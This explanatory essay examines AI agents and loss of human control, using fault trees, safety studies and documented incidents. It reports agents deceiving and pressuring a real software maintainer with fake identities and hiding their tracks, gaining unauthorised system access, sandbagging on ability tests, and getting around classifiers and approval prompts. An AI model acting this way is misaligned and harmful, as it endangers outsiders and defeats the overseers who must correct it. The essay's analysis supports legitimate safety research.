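An agent that had to act against people's wishes would need abilities beyond programming, persuasion and coordination, including planning over long periods. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That finding is now out of date for work a computer can check, because METR's November measurements show the best models completing tasks that take a person about a working week. The UK AI Security Institute also finds that the length of computer security tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months.

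Finishing a week-long task is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the agent may have succeeded through repeated attempts. Shevlane and colleagues define long-horizon planning to include adapting to unexpected obstacles and working in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. An agent with a test suite can try a hundred fixes and keep the one that passes, but it may get only one attempt to win over a suspicious finance director.

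The evidence on whether models have situational awareness looks contradictory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is part of a test. In some experiments, models scored lower on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the evidence leans slightly against situational awareness.

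Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties in models available up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged six properties "weakly plausible", including persuasion and strategic deception. This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies of situational awareness could not separate a model's self-knowledge from memorisation, and more generous scoring could have reversed the verdict on that property.

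Both findings can be true, because a model may notice that a prompt looks artificial without knowing much about itself. Noticing this may be enough to weaken oversight. If an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, the shop owner will learn little from trial runs about what it does on an ordinary night.

An agent with money and computing power could pay for services and keep running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists earning or seizing these resources among the abilities that could undermine human control. It cites projects in which agents earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Earlier that year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computers from cloud providers. An agent would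 not need to pass these checks if a person opened the account for it.

An agent that could run copies of itself would be harder to stop, because people would have to find and disable every copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) tests this ability and divides it into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's own files, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The five models tested succeeded at many of the component tasks but did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of a complete sequence on poorly defended machines, in which performance rose steeply from one generation of models to the next.

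An AI agent can make many decisions without copying itself or acquiring its own computers. The agent that sets a shop's prices needs no copies of itself and runs on a computer its owner already pays for. Even the thousand agents in the second Fermat run used machines that Anthropic supplied.

### Necessary and substitute abilities

Unlike a list, a fault tree shows which abilities an agent needs together and which can replace one another. Safety engineers build these trees by putting the unwanted event at the top and working down through the conditions that could produce it. A fire, for example, needs both fuel and a spark, but the spark could come from either a match or a faulty wire.

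If the conditions are independent and all of them must hold, the probability that they do is the product of their individual probabilities. If any one of these conditions is enough, the probability that at least one holds is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each fails.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a change to the live site that the owner would reject after a proper look. To succeed, the agent has to write working code and get it released. In this example, the probabilities are invented for illustration, and the agent writes working code with probability 0.9. If a reviewer has to approve the change, the agent persuades them with probability 0.1. If the agent has permission to release changes without asking, release is certain.

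| Agent | Chance of working code | Chance of release | Chance the change goes live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| No permission, perfect programmer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| No permission, twice as persuasive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Release permission | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Release permission, poor programmer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

If the agent lacks permission, better programming skills hardly help it, because the reviewer is the main obstacle. Doubling the agent's persuasiveness doubles its chance of success, while granting it permission multiplies that chance by ten.

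Repeated attempts can also make up for weak persuasion. If the agent without permission has a 0.09 chance of succeeding on each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.61. A limit of two attempts would keep that chance at about 0.17, so oversight can reduce the risk by limiting attempts, without changing the agent or the reviewer.

### A permission can replace an ability

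In the example, the permission has the same effect as perfect persuasion. The poor programmer with permission is more than three times as likely to get its change onto the site as the strong programmer without it. A company that tested only the two agents' abilities would wrongly conclude that the strong programmer is the greater risk.

Which abilities are enough therefore depends on oversight. The agent needs both programming and persuasion if the reviewer is attentive, but only programming if there is no reviewer. A careless reviewer gives nearly the same result as no reviewer. If the reviewer approves nine in ten bad changes without reading them, the agent's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even with no talent for persuasion.

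The same substitution works for most of the supporting abilities. An agent with a company payment card does not have to earn money, and an agent that a company already runs on a thousand machines does not have to copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Tests of whether an agent can earn money on its own are a poor measure of the risk once it has access to someone else's money.

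Permissions can only partly substitute for abilities. An agent that can't write working code can't make use of permission to release code unless a person or another agent writes the code. A company can also withdraw a permission immediately, but it may be unable to remove an ability from a model.

An agent can also use its abilities to gain permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them. If the shop's agent persuaded the owner just once that reviews were a waste of time, each later bad change would have a 0.9 chance of succeeding, up from 0.09. A request for a standing permission therefore deserves much more scrutiny than a request to release one page.

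### Do abilities rise together?

One objection to lists of abilities is that they treat correlated abilities as separate, which could be misleading. A model that gets better at reasoning will probably get better at programming, planning and persuasion too.

One problem with counting indicators is that they can overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use warning levels from 0 to 5, and one sign of level 4 is three or more indicators in a single case. If an agent secretly plans to avoid shutdown and lies to its owner about it, that one episode could count as scheming, deception and self-preserving behaviour. The three indicators would then be little more evidence than one.

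Correlation is also a problem for the fault tree, because multiplying probabilities assumes that the events are independent. The size of the error depends on the tree. Suppose a job needs four abilities and the agent succeeds at each half the time. If the successes are independent, it completes the job about 6 percent of the time. If all four abilities fail in the same cases, it completes the job half the time. The chance of completing a job can never be higher than the chance of completing its hardest step. In the shop example, persuading the reviewer has a probability of 0.1, so correlation could raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds only from 0.09 to 0.10.

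It makes a much larger difference to the ten attempts. If one reviewer in ten can be persuaded and the other nine never give in, returning to the same reviewer leaves the chance of success at about 0.10. The figure of 0.61 would be more accurate if the agent could try a different reviewer each time.

Correlation between abilities is a reason to worry about combinations even when each separate result looks moderate. If newer models improve at all four steps together, and the success rate at each step rises from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of completing the whole job rises from 6 to 41 percent. At 95 percent for each step, it is 81 percent. Separate tests would show steady progress while the models went from rarely completing the job to usually completing it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they assess each property on its own and do not model how the properties work together. Testing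 a complete job would avoid this problem, but it costs more, and realistic tests can be dangerous.

### Does general intelligence matter more?

A broader objection to lists of abilities is that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn whatever ability it lacked, or find a way to manage without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers a version of this view, in which systems are hardest to control when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future driverless car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but would pose little risk of loss of control because it could only drive.

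The objection is correct that a general system might use routes nobody put in the tree. Suppose the shop's agent also has a 0.05 chance of finding a working password in an old file, much as the PocketOS agent found a token. Its chance of getting the change released rises from 0.1 to 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 0.145, and its chance of success rises from 0.09 to about 0.13. Omitting a route therefore makes the tree's estimate too low, and the error is likely to be larger for a more resourceful agent.

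Still, general intelligence alone is a poor guide to what current agents can decide, because their abilities remain uneven. Models that can put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in about a day do not yet meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Autonomy, one of the three properties in the Singapore account, also depends on what people allow agents to do.

Lists of abilities are also more useful for choosing safeguards than a single measure of intelligence, which would not show which safeguard is needed. An owner who knows that persuasion is the agent's easiest route can add a second reviewer, and one who fears that a password was left in the files can search for it.

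### Why there is no agreed threshold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts do not agree on which combination or level of abilities would be enough for loss of control. So there is no agreed rule that, for example, a certain level of programming plus a certain level of persuasion is too dangerous. Carlsmith had never heard of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists.

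Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in 2025, declined to set thresholds for combinations of abilities. They found no consensus on which abilities are necessary or what each one consists of. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system must be able to copy itself for autonomous replication to be a serious risk. They also found no agreement on what level of ability is too high. Anthropic defined one of its thresholds for AI research as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind based one of its own on how much AI had sped up AI development. Finally, they found no accepted way to account for how abilities add to one another's effects. They therefore focused on where people use a system, what it can access and what it is allowed to do.

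These reasons are persuasive, and better measurements would remove only some of them. Suppose the shop owner will accept at most a 5 percent chance that a bad change goes live. If a reviewer checks each change and the agent gets one attempt, the agent is acceptable if it persuades the reviewer at most about 5.6 percent of the time. If the agent has permission to release changes itself, making it less persuasive can't reduce the risk enough. The owner would have to choose an agent whose code almost never worked, or withdraw the permission.

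## Combined abilities in real incidents and trials

Experts have not agreed on a threshold for a dangerous combination of abilities, but agents have already used several abilities together on real targets and with real money. In July 2026, agents in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a public software project. In 2025, a hacking group used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Since 2025, agents have run a vending business, a shop and a café. People still made some of the decisions in every case, but which decisions they made usually differed from case to case.

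### The UK cyber tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well new models could carry out cyberattacks. It gives an agent a challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network, and leaves it to work alone over many steps. In July 2026 it tested seven models on two such networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. The agents took them on the live internet, against real people and organisations.

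AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers that normally block dangerous behaviour. The public cannot get the models in this form. AISI had also set no stated limit on what the agents could use their internet access for. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

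Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The rate for Mythos 5, about one in five, is high, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

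The sustained effort was also the most serious. The agent found an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to extracts from AISI's technical report on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026), it seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task. It wrote a change that contained malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and created fake identities, including a supposedly independent reviewer, to press one maintainer to approve the change. When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. AISI found that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

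This agent combined programming, planning and deception over more than a day to pursue a target it had probably chosen by mistake. Programming alone would not have been enough, because only a maintainer could accept the code. The maintainer refused, but someone else who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, so the agent briefly gained access to that environment only.

The agents also coordinated to some extent, although AISI was testing them separately. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these, but it is still unclear how much this helped them.

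AISI did not monitor the tests in real time. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but one refusal is weak evidence that other reviewers would catch such a change. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so.

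### Was the test to blame?

Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' internet access. Because the safeguards were also off, Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". On this view, the incident is mainly evidence that the test was badly built.

AISI accepts part of the criticism. Its choices made the behaviour possible, and in a number of runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Open internet access explains how an agent could contact a stranger, but not why it lied to one. Five of the seven models did not behave this way, although they may have lacked the ability rather than the inclination, and AISI ran each of the five only about nine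 times on average.

Another objection is that the model may have believed it was in a simulation, but the evidence is mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

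If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it knew to be real. But the maintainer was real and faced the same pressure either way. Such a false belief can also do damage. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions had wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. In one run, Claude reasoned that its plan would be "not okay" on the real internet, decided its surroundings were staged, and went ahead. Software it published then ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had no connection to the test.

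The model's belief that it is in a simulation does more to excuse its behavior than to reassure people. Developers train and test models on many artificial situations, and a model that has learned to expect them might also mistake an unusual but real work request for an exercise.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI's models turned out to be responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank behind the seven warning indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed, rates that incident, Anthropic's and the UK one at level 2 on its scale, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). IST gave this rating because the behaviour moved from test environments to real systems and because several signs pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised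 resource acquisition.

IST considers the UK case the most worrying because the agent also used deception and manipulation. The case therefore has three indicators, which is one of the signs of level 4, but IST gave a lower rating, so it evidently did not go by the count alone. The lower rating seems right because people could still stop the agents once they noticed them. IST's figures for the UK case, 15 of 17 actions by Mythos 5, differ from AISI's 17 of 19, but this does not affect the rating.

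IST also finds that in all the incidents, someone had disabled some of the safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The organisations running the tests could change all three conditions, none of which is an ability of the model. AISI is now adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each challenge can be solved in the intended way.

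### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which Claude did what its operators wanted, unlike the agents in the UK tests, which acted against the wishes of the people who ran them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

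The operation relied mostly on programming and coordination. The group's software used Claude as an orchestrator, which divided each attack into small technical tasks for other instances of Claude and tracked the results over several days. Persuasion mattered too, but it came from the human operators, who got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting what the work was for.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours and the operator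 for five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was roughly 3 to 5 percent in each example. Claude worked at a pace no person could match, with several operations a second at its peak.

However, the 80 to 90 percent figure measures how much of the work AI did. Like the share of code that AI writes, it is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. The estimate may also be too high, because Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude and could not see what the operators planned among themselves or did with other tools.

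It is harder to judge how much authority the operators kept at the approval points. Claude searched the stolen data, sorted it by value and wrote the summary, and the operator then approved what to take. An operator with only five minutes and that summary would depend on Claude much as the prosecutor depended on the police officer's file. Anthropic does not report how often the operators rejected Claude's recommendations, so nobody outside the group can tell how carefully they reviewed them.

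The operators had a strong reason to be careful, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. They had to validate its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Better models remove this kind of obstacle. If Aghion and Tirole are right that superiors check proposals less when they trust them more, the operators would have checked a more accurate model's work less at the same approval points. A few months earlier, in a case that Anthropic identified in June 2025, people had directed the intrusions much more closely.

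This human approval did not protect the victims, because the people giving it wanted the attack to succeed. Anthropic's oversight ended the campaign. The sustained activity eventually triggered the company's detection systems, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A company can cut off users this way only when it runs the model itself, not when a group runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

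### Businesses run by AI

Running a small business takes a wider mix of abilities than hacking. An agent has to plan, buy, set prices, deal with customers and sometimes manage staff, and no program can check most of the results. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a safety startup, began testing this in 2025 with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude ran the shop under the name Claudius and lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

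Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius became reliable at finding products, pricing them to leave a margin and completing sales, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it answered a request, where previously it had promised a low price and fast delivery on the spot. People still approved every purchase, because Claudius had no way to pay.

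Adding an AI manager helped much less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the full price. It approved roughly 89 percent of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than a hundred. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

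Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote about the manager's name, Claudius announced that an employee had become chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to retake control. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tried the system manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave more like a friend than a merchant.

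These losses show that an agent that is easy to persuade can pass decisions from the people who deployed it to anyone who can send it a message. When a reporter talks the shopkeeper agent into a price of zero, the owner loses real authority over prices, mostly to the reporter rather than to the agent.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the vending machine led to AI-run shops and cafés within about a year. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves significant purchases. By August 2026, the shop had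 made sales but no profit.

That month the shop dismissed a worker for the first time, after the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so it issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Without them, the worker would probably have kept the job. By that test the company held much of the real authority over the dismissal, even though Luna had written both the policy and the recommendation. Andon Labs is also the formal employer of all the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

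In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café since April 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona started competently, arranging electricity and internet, advertising jobs, obtaining permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. Its daily decisions were much worse. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and sometimes ordered bread too late to make sandwiches. Andon Labs suspects that old orders had dropped out of Mona's context window. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and used more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

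The staff noticed many of the mistakes, but apparently only after Mona had placed the orders. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Andon Labs says Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

The newest results are no better. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café earns in revenue.

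These results are good evidence that these agents make poor managers, but weaker evidence about agents in general. Many new cafés lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs had no human-run café to compare with Mona's. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The trials also show that an agent needs little ability to take over decisions that people used to make. Mythos 5 could plan and write an attack on a software project, but it could not decide what the project accepted. Mona bought eggs that nobody could cook, but it has decided what a café buys for more than six months because its owners gave it permission and a budget.

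### The three cases compared

| | UK cyber tests (2026) | Espionage campaign (2025) | AI-run businesses (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities combined | Programming, planning and deception, with some unplanned coordination | Programming, data analysis and planned coordination | Planning, buying, pricing and managing staff, with little resistance to persuasion |
| Decisions people made | AISI set the challenge and the conditions; the maintainer decided whether to accept the code | Operators chose the targets and approved the attacks, the use of stolen passwords and the data to take | Owners set the aim and the budget, approved large purchases and reviewed the dismissal |
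| Oversight | General security monitoring, with nobody watching the runs; the maintainer's review | Brief approvals by the operators; Anthropic's monitoring of its users | Wide daily freedom, with people able to step in |
| What stopped or limited the harm | The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert | Claude's errors slowed the operators, and Anthropic banned their accounts over ten days | Limited budgets, human approvals, corrections by employees and guaranteed pay |
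| Known harm | None found | A handful of successful intrusions | Financial losses |

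## When human oversight works and when it is nominal

Human oversight works when someone can notice a bad action, understand it, and stop or reverse it in time. It is nominal when it is formally in place but rarely changes what happens. In the UK cyber tests, a maintainer examined a malicious change and rejected it. Crane was watching when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, but did not understand what had happened until the data was gone.

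### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what results from it, for example with a stop button that works.
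- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests due weight.

A person can meet these four conditions without perfect knowledge or much time. For example, a factory worker who presses the stop button just before a robot would injure a coworker can meet all of them. How much power and knowledge a person needs depends on the setting, so the same arrangement might be enough for a shop's web page but not for a hospital's drug doses. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough in a given case.

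On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. If a company puts an employee in charge of an agent the employee cannot understand or stop, it has neither an effective overseer nor anyone it can fairly blame. People in that position seem to sense their lack of knowledge and influence. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one.

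A fast agent can undermine each condition. The shop owner's stop key helps little if a page goes live before the owner can press it. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option".

An approval prompt restores the owner's causal power, because the agent has to wait for an answer. But the prompt may show only the name of a script, and the owner would have to read its 300 lines of code to learn that it also deletes old orders. By the 150th prompt of the evening, the owner's attention may have wandered. Sterz and colleagues blame the job for this, since a normal person cannot stay alert through a task that dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy.

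The owner also wants the checkout to work before the weekend, and every refusal causes a delay. This is a conflict of roles, like that of a recruiter who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Most people who use agents have this conflict, because they both want the work done and have to approve it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts, and published the results in August 2026 when it announced that Claude Code would stop using such prompts by default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved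 it. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 harmful commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6. The other counts follow by subtraction.

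| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

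Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change. Habit or fatigue is a likely reason for the testers' decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

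Data from ordinary use also suggest that people pay less attention to permission prompts than to larger decisions. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Plans are easier to judge because they appear less often and describe the whole job in plain language. But inattention may not explain the whole gap, since most individual commands are harmless and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

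Many users had already removed some of the permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. Auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption, and Anthropic told customers in the same announcement that teams using it produce about 25 percent more code changes. The experiment was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database, so they may have been less careful than real users. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

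Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

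Neither comparison shows that the classifier is better than a careful person. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real dangerous actions, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

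Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands in the experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection in these tests came from the models rather than the classifier.

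Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that a classifier might miss. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them steals data. The command would look routine to a person as well. Willison therefore prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, because that protection does not depend on anyone recognising the attack.

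The testers' 13.6 percent catch rate may not apply to people working on their own systems. But even if those people caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a long series of routine prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about how well an expert would review one important change.

### Less oversight or a different kind?

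Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use found that experienced users approved fewer actions manually but interrupted more often. As users gained experience, sessions without manual approval rose from about 20 to over 40 percent, and interruptions rose from 5 to around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work). Anthropic interprets both changes as a shift in how users oversee agents, from approving each action to stepping in when necessary.

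If people catch few dangerous commands through approval prompts, they may lose little by giving the prompts up. Interventions can also become rarer because there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The same figures could mean that people are overseeing less. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interrupting. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual, but users most often interrupt to supply context or corrections. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from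 users changing a setting they never wanted.

We can't tell from the interruption rate which of these readings is correct. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 turns contain a harmful action. A user who interrupts 90 times to add information could miss all five, while a user who interrupts only five times could stop every one.

A company could measure the difference by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch, in effect repeating Anthropic's experiment with its own staff and systems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining. They warn, however, that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

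An agent can make oversight easier by asking for help. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. But this depends on the agent recognising when it is uncertain. The PocketOS agent guessed when it should have asked its owner.

Monitoring may also work less well outside software. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent may need as much expertise as writing one would require.

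### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a doctor might accept a program's diagnosis without examining the scan. The bias can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The bias is strongest with systems that usually work because, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, reviewers rarely gain anything from checking them. After a while without errors, people can become less careful, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". The reviewer then knows too little to recognize the rare case in which the agent is wrong.

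People who see a machine's answer first can also become anchored to it. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend may notice evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. Making people think for themselves first seems to help somewhat, but they tend to like such systems less.

Expertise does not seem to prevent this kind of influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. They had to estimate how well an advisory programme worked for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The analysis involved four choices between defensible methods, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar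 spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that view. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's four random preferences alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

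Most specialists did not describe this influence afterwards. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says the result challenges the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work.

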